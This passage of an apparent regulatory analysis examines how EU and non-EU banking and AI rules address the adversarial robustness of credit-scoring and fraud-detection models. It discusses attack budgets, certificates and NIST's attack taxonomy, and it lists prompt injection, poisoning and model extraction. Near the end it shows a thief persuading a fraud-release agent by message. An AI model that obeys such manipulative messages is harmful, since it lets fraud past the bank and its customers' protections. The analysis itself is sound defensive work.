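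It's also unclear whether a dishonest applicant is an "unauthorised third party". The lender has invited the applicant to fill in the form, so one could argue that a false income is a data quality problem and not an attack on the system. The word "mistake" is also awkward, because if the toy applicant claims to earn $87,000, the model applies its rules correctly and the mistake lies in the record. The opposing argument is that the lender authorises only truthful applications. This argument seems stronger, because applicants are the most obvious people to try to evade a credit model, and paragraph 5's reference to evasion would have little effect in credit scoring if the paragraph didn't cover them.

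The duties also apply to the whole AI system. OwnYourAI reports that Nolte and colleagues want technical solutions to address the system's components, not just the machine-learning model. A lender can therefore meet part of the duty with document checks, rules that reject impossible records, or human review, but a certificate for the model alone can't show that the system complies.

### What the 2026 amendment changed for banks

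The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It didn't change the wording of Article 15, but it postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

The rules apply to systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining the same model on newer loans may not count as a significant change, but replacing a scorecard with boosted trees probably would. A lender that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 15, possibly for years.

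The amendment also affects banks that depend on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus adds breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to fines. Access matters for certification because a tree verifier needs every threshold and leaf value in the model. A bank that wants certificates should therefore ask for the model file in the contract. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, but banks can usually inspect the code of those tools.

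The Commission can limit certain duties, including those in Article 15, for AI in products such as medical devices where product-safety law already provides equal protection. Banks can't benefit from this for credit scoring, even where banking law covers the same risk, because credit scoring is high-risk under Annex III rather than product law. Lenders that are small or medium-sized companies, or slightly larger "small mid-caps", can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

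### Who checks a credit model

Under the Act, a bank that develops its own scoring model is the model's provider, while a bank that buys one is usually a deployer and has lighter duties. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains, a deployer can become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that asks a general chatbot to score loan applicants could therefore take on a provider's full duties.

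For credit scoring, Article 43 requires the provider to carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then declares that the system conforms, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to examine the model or its robustness results first.

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council state that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessors can be designated. The new list of competences for these assessors includes a code for systems that process structured data, which fits a credit model. But that code can be used only with another for biometrics or a regulated product, so a credit scorer cannot get an official certificate this way. A bank can still hire a testing company such as TÜV AUSTRIA and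 use the audit as evidence in its own assessment.

Under Article 17 of the AI Act, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law meets most of the requirement to have a quality management system. The bank must still meet the Act's own rules on risk management, monitoring after deployment and reporting serious incidents. Following the governance rules in financial law doesn't count as proof that the model satisfies Article 15.

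After deployment, the national authority that already supervises the bank's financial business enforces the Act by default, although a country can choose another authority. The default would be BaFin in Germany and the ACPR in France. The ECB doesn't enforce the Act, but national authorities must send it findings that could matter for its supervision of banks.

The Omnibus keeps this arrangement for banks that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office would normally supervise a system when the same company developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council made an exception for financial institutions, so national supervisors still oversee their credit models.

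A bank's choice of attack budget may therefore go unexamined until a supervisor asks about it. The supervisor can start with the technical documentation, which has to record the robustness metrics and test results. But to judge a certified accuracy of, say, 85%, the supervisor would also need to know whether the attack budget included the changes applicants can really make.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

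Providers can make their assessment easier by following harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these for the AI Act at the Commission's request. A standard becomes harmonised when the EU publishes its reference in the Official Journal. After that, if a provider follows the standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in another way.

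In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three drafts that had reached public enquiry, on risk management, quality management and cybersecurity. None was specifically about robustness, and the other standards were still in preparation. If Nolte and colleagues' reading is right, the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most likely place for rules on adversarial inputs. A draft creates no presumption of conformity, so a bank that follows one early still has to justify its methods. In July, legislators were still using the delay in preparing the standards as one of their main arguments for postponing the Annex III duties.

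Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The Omnibus adds a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. If a high-risk system falls under that law and meets certain conditions, the authorities must treat it as meeting those requirements. This could help a company that sells scoring software, but it rarely helps a bank with an in-house model, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the market.

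Under the narrower reading of robustness, these routes could become the main official way to show resistance to adversarial inputs. The tests behind such an attestation would determine how strong it is as evidence that a model can withstand altered loan applications.

The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes much closer to the certificates in the research literature. It sets out how to choose, apply and manage formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system) to assess robustness. It covers only neural networks, not the tree ensembles that many banks use. A bank could apply the general approach to trees, but following the standard creates no presumption of conformity because it is not harmonised under the Act.

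### Banking and payments law

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to write the EU's detailed banking rules, compared the AI Act with existing financial law in November 2025. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it focused on credit scoring and described how EU financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. But the EBA noted that for cybersecurity, data governance and human oversight, the Act doesn't let banks count compliance with their existing duties towards the new ones. A bank must therefore show that its credit model meets Article 15 even if its IT security already satisfies its banking supervisor.

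Most of those existing security duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks' IT systems whether they score loans or detect fraud, so for fraud detectors it is the binding rule closest to Article 15. At least once a year, all but the smallest financial institutions must test all IT systems that support critical or important functions. DORA's list of suitable tests includes vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests, but not tests with adversarial inputs.

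Some institutions must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. The testers could try to get disguised payments past the fraud detector, but only if the bank and its supervisor include this in the plan. In ordinary penetration tests, testers look for ways to gain unauthorized access. A thief with a stolen card doesn't need such access, because submitting a payment is enough to attack the model. A bank could therefore pass every conventional test even if a thief could fool its fraud detector by spending 30 cents to change the device and email domain.

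In its 2025 guide to internal models, the ECB explains how it interprets the rules for models that calculate capital. Its main expectations for machine learning are that banks can explain their models and that better performance justifies the added complexity. Neither expectation involves testing the model on altered inputs. EU capital rules also require banks to check that the data entering these models are accurate, complete and appropriate. These checks may catch a falsely stated income, but they don't show how the model would respond to one they missed. Linklaters reports that the ECB, in its workshops on banks' wider use of AI, found few examples of banks adapting their data standards to AI and plans to follow up on data quality.

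Consumer law affects the difficulty of an attack more directly. Under the Mortgage Credit Directive, lenders must verify the information they use to assess creditworthiness, with independently verifiable documents where necessary. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, contains a similar rule for other consumer loans. These checks make it harder to overstate income and so narrow the range of changes that a certificate has to cover.

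National supervisors have mostly published principles. In its 2021 principles for algorithms in decision-making, BaFin calls for accurate, robust and reproducible results. In a 2020 discussion paper, the ACPR proposed judging models on data management, performance, stability and explainability. Neither document sets an attack budget or a minimum share of records that must withstand an attack.

### Thresholds and proofs

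Neither the AI Act nor DORA sets a minimum certified accuracy or requires a formal proof. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the provider chooses both, as long as they suit the system's purpose. For example, a lender could decide that at least 95% of declined applications must stay declined under any increase in stated income of up to €10,000. Certificates could directly show that the model meets this threshold. The article wouldn't rule out another lender instead choosing a threshold for how often a particular attack succeeds.

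Payments law sets binding numerical limits for fraud but not for robustness. EU rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning that customers confirm their identity in two independent ways. A payment company can skip this for a low-risk card payment of up to €100 only if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%. The limit falls to 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and 0.01% for payments of up to €500. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days.

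Disguised frauds count towards this rate like any others, so a company can lose its exemption if thieves learn to fool its detector. But the rate reflects all the company's defences and rises only after money has been stolen, so a company with a fragile detector can stay below the limit until someone discovers how to get past it.

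## What supervisors outside the European Union expect

Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore set out how banks should test their models mostly through guidance, so a bank that departs from it doesn't break the law, though its supervisor may ask why. The US guidance for conventional fraud and credit models doesn't mention attacks. The newer US supervisory material that does is mainly about generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which take actions on their own.

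### Binding law

US law affects robustness indirectly, by determining what an applicant has to do to change a field in the application. Regulation Z requires mortgage lenders to verify income with reasonably reliable third-party records, but lets credit card issuers rely on the income the applicant states. Someone who wants to add $11,000 to their income therefore has to get a false record past the mortgage lender, but only has to type a different number for the card. A certificate for the card model has to cover a much wider range of incomes to give the same protection. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules also require mortgage lenders to get evidence of income.

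Another US rule requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, or that they have a right to ask for them. One reason on the government's sample form is that the applicant's income is too low for the amount requested. An applicant given this reason could ask for a smaller loan, but could also overstate their income. Lenders can't withhold the reasons to protect the model, so a realistic attack budget should account for applicants knowing roughly which fields matter.

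Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets binding validation requirements for credit scoring systems that use an applicant's age. The lender must develop and validate such a system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The aim is to show that the score still predicts repayment, so a model can pass even if a small change to one field would reverse most of its decisions.

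### The US guidance on conventional models

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers traditional statistical models and other AI models, so it applies to both scorecards and boosted-tree fraud detectors. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models.

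The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank could face action on those grounds if its fraud detector proved easy to fool, but not simply for skipping a robustness test.

Nothing in the text refers to attacks, adversarial inputs or fraud. Its examples of testing include trying the model on records left out of its development or from a later period, comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and assessing the quality and relevance of the data, none of which requires a bank to alter records.

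Validation has three parts: checking that the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. Comparing outputs with outcomes reveals an attack only after it has succeeded, and only if the bank finds out that the payment was fraudulent. A certificate would fit better under the design check. Under the guidance, validators should identify a model's limitations, and a small r* is one. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. These experts would do best to concentrate on a certificate's attack budget, because software can check much of the proof but not whether $30 is a realistic limit for a thief.

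Several details matter more for fraud than the general wording suggests:

- The definition of a model excludes purely rule-based processes. If a bank lets payments below $50 skip its fraud detector, the detector is within the guidance, but the rule that lets a thief avoid it isn't.
- Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may not allow this. A sudden wave of fraud could be such a case. The bank might then run a retrained detector before anyone has computed new certificates for it. The guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.
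- A vendor may not give the bank its code or methodology. The principles still apply, but the bank then can't run a tree verifier, only attacks that need nothing more than the model's scores or decisions.

### What the 2011 guidance had asked for

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the cover letter known as SR 26-2, says that new guidance replaces SR 11-7, issued in 2011. SR 11-7 came closer than the new guidance to calling for robustness. It told banks, where appropriate, to check how small changes in a model's inputs affected its output, and warned that an unexpectedly large response could indicate an unstable model. It also recommended changing several inputs at once and testing extreme values.

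The advice to vary several inputs at once would have helped the tester of the toy credit model, who changed one field at a time and so missed the two-field change that succeeds. The 2026 text has no equivalent passage. Banks can keep doing the analysis, and many probably still require it in their internal policies.

Even so, the 2011 passage didn't describe an adversarial test. An analyst studying sensitivity usually makes a few plausible changes and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount, whereas an attacker searches for a combination of changes that flips the answer. In the toy model, raising the income from $76,000 to $79,000 has no effect, so an analyst who stopped there could conclude that the model is stable.

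According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 interagency statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

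### Guidance in the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that limit the harm when a model falls short. A bank can apply the last principle when a model has a poor robustness result. For example, if a lender finds that small changes in stated income often flip its credit model's decisions, it could send applications near the cut-off to a person, or cap the loans the model can approve alone.

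Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, which explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The guideline applies to a model from design to retirement, and OSFI asks institutions to match their controls to the model's risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI guidelines in November 2025. Its proposal covers oversight by the board and senior management, an inventory of AI uses, and controls such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management.

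| | Legal force | Institutions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Issued April 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Banks with permission to use internal models for capital | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada E-23 | Supervisory expectations | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | In effect from May 2027 |
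| Singapore AI guidelines | Proposed as guidelines | All financial institutions, in proportion to their use of AI | Consultation closed January 2026; proposed 12-month transition |

None of the four sets an attack budget or a minimum certified accuracy. They differ more in how much pressure they put on a bank. The PRA expects the firms it covers to assess themselves against its principles and fix the gaps, whereas the US agencies have said they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from theirs. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can consider a breach in its overall assessment of an institution.

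A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India went further on attacks in August 2025, recommending that financial institutions carry out red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, throughout the life of an AI system and more often for higher-risk models. The recommendation is addressed to the regulator and the industry and is not binding.

### An aid for US examiners

On 4 November 2026, seven months after the model guidance, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework addresses the systems that the agencies had left out of that guidance. Following an executive order, US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence.

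The framework lists credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses it covers. But according to a footnote in OCC (2026), the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models, and the April principles apply to models that are neither. An examiner looking at a boosted-tree credit model would therefore start from the April principles, which don't mention attacks.

The OCC's framework has little legal force. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), points out that its wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

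It does deal with attacks, however. The National Law Review lists several that it names:

- prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a system reads;
- data and model poisoning;
- model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers;
- leaks of sensitive information.

Model extraction is the closest of these to the attacks on fraud detectors described earlier, because a thief can test disguised payments on the extracted copy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework also includes adversarial and red-team testing, along with audit and independent challenge, among the ways to show that controls work.

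How much testing a system needs depends on the consequences of failure, including whether anyone can reverse the decision. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes four risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. This ranking is sensible and isn't specific to generative AI, since a scorecard that approves loans instantly can do as much damage as a chatbot that does so. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

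Agents can also undermine a certificate for a conventional model. Greenberg Traurig says examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds. Suppose a boosted-tree detector flags a $2,000 payment, and a certificate proves that the thief couldn't have avoided the flag for less than $30. An agent then reads the customer's messages and decides whether to release the payment. If the thief can persuade the agent with a message, the payment goes through even though the certificate is still valid. The bank would need to test the detector and the agent together.

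The certificates described so far are of limited help with the agent itself, because they apply to a fixed model with a defined list of fields, whereas an agent's input can be any text. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs or its behaviour changes when a supplier updates the model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The same advice would suit a conventional fraud detector, where average accuracy can hide a successful attack.

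### Voluntary frameworks

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury published a more detailed set of controls, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It adapts a general AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says government and industry developed the financial services framework together, partly because inconsistent terms and uneven practices had made AI hard to oversee. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) reports that executives from more than 100 financial institutions took part in the wider project.

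The framework contains 230 control objectives, sorted by stage of AI adoption. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* explains that a bank can answer a questionnaire to find its stage and skip the controls that don't yet apply. This keeps the work manageable, but a bank's stage may be a poor guide to its exposure. A small bank whose only AI system is a fraud detector bought from a vendor would probably count as an early adopter, yet thieves can attack that detector as easily as one at a large bank.

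No bank has to use the framework, but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and supplier contracts (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A KPMG diagram lists SR 11-7 among the documents that informed the framework, but the agencies replaced SR 11-7 two months after the framework came out. A bank that adopted the framework in February may therefore be following model guidance that its supervisor has since dropped.

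NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, addresses adversarial inputs more directly than any of the supervisory documents. It classifies them as evasion attacks, separate from poisoning and privacy attacks. It also distinguishes attackers by what they know, from those who can see the whole model to those who see only its answers. This distinction is useful for a bank's robustness statement, because a model that withstands an outsider who sees only approvals and refusals may not withstand an employee who has copied the model file.

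The taxonomy lists three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. The last two can produce certificates. NIST warns that formal verification takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large models, but this warning concerns neural networks. For tree ensembles, the multi-level bound of Chen and colleagues took seconds per record at most. A bank that read only the taxonomy could conclude that proofs were impractical for its tree-based credit model when they might take an afternoon. The taxonomy is a reference work and does not require any particular test.

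NIST is also developing voluntary documents on testing AI. In July 2025 it published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, was open for comment until 30 January 2026, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. Neither document is specific to finance.

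FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, published *Adversarial AI Frameworks* in 2024. It is mostly about generative AI but has a section on evasion attacks described by NIST. The UK government has a voluntary code on AI cyber security for all sectors. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as the basis for a planned global standard. A UK bank could use the code to plan security tests, but it doesn't come from a financial supervisor.

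### Whether supervisors should prescribe tests

The US agencies prefer principles because they think a practice that works for one bank may be inappropriate for another with different risks or a different use for the same model. Research on attack costs partly supports this view. A lender that verifies income faces different attackers from one that doesn't, so a single official attack budget would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

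When supervisors prescribe a test, banks also have a reason to prepare for that particular test. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, training a transformer on one-step gradient attacks made it much more robust to the same attack but not to random noise. If a supervisor had chosen the gradient attack as its official test, that model would have looked excellent, and boosted trees, on which such attacks don't work, would have passed without special training.

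Banks already have a financial reason to find weaknesses themselves. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and UK payment firms must reimburse most customers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters trick them into sending a bank transfer. This incentive is stronger for large, visible losses than for losses that build up slowly. It also doesn't cover some of the harm to honest customers when a bank responds to fraud by blocking more payments.

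One argument for more prescriptive guidance is that banks are unsure what supervisors want. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without putting anything in its place. It argues that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors these models, and that the bank will have to guess what counts as a good answer. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though the agencies called it guidance. On that view, calling a document non-binding doesn't settle how much weight examiners will give it. The 2026 guidance is more explicitly non-binding than SR 11-7, so a bank would have better grounds to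 object to criticism that rests only on the guidance's text.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK government for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, and called for stress tests built around AI. It also wanted the FCA to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply. The FCA has argued that its existing rules are enough without separate ones for AI. AI stress tests would examine how firms and markets cope with a shock involving AI. They could include a mass attack on fraud detectors, but they wouldn't measure how many individual records a model would still classify the same way if their inputs were altered.

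International bodies' positions are closer to the supervisors' than to the committee's. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, found in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024) that existing rules already cover most of the risks, although authorities might need to add guidance in areas such as model risk management. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, asked authorities to collect better data on AI use and check whether their frameworks were adequate. Neither body proposed a standard robustness test.

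The FSB's concern about dependence on a few suppliers, however, suggests a reason for common tests. If 40 banks buy the same fraud detector, a thief who learns to disguise a payment at one can probably do it at the others. Each bank weighs only its own losses when deciding how much testing to pay for, and may assume that another bank has checked the product. One shared test of the supplier's model would cost less than 40 separate ones, but each bank would still have to test the model with its own cut-offs and assumptions about what customers can change.

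The Treasury's framework falls between the two positions because it is detailed but voluntary. In the Treasury's announcement, Josh Magri, head of the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, praised it as practical guidance that both community banks and multinationals could scale to their needs. Common control objectives make it easier to compare what banks have done, but the results are comparable only if the banks also use similar attackers, budgets and time limits.

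In 2026, supervisors have given other AI risks priority over the robustness of conventional models. In May, the OCC warned that AI was helping criminals commit fraud and lowering the skill needed for cyberattacks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's November framework concentrated on generative systems and agents. But criminals with better tools can also find weaknesses in an ordinary fraud detector more quickly. A bank that spends its testing budget on new agents may also have less left for testing the boosted trees that still score its payments.
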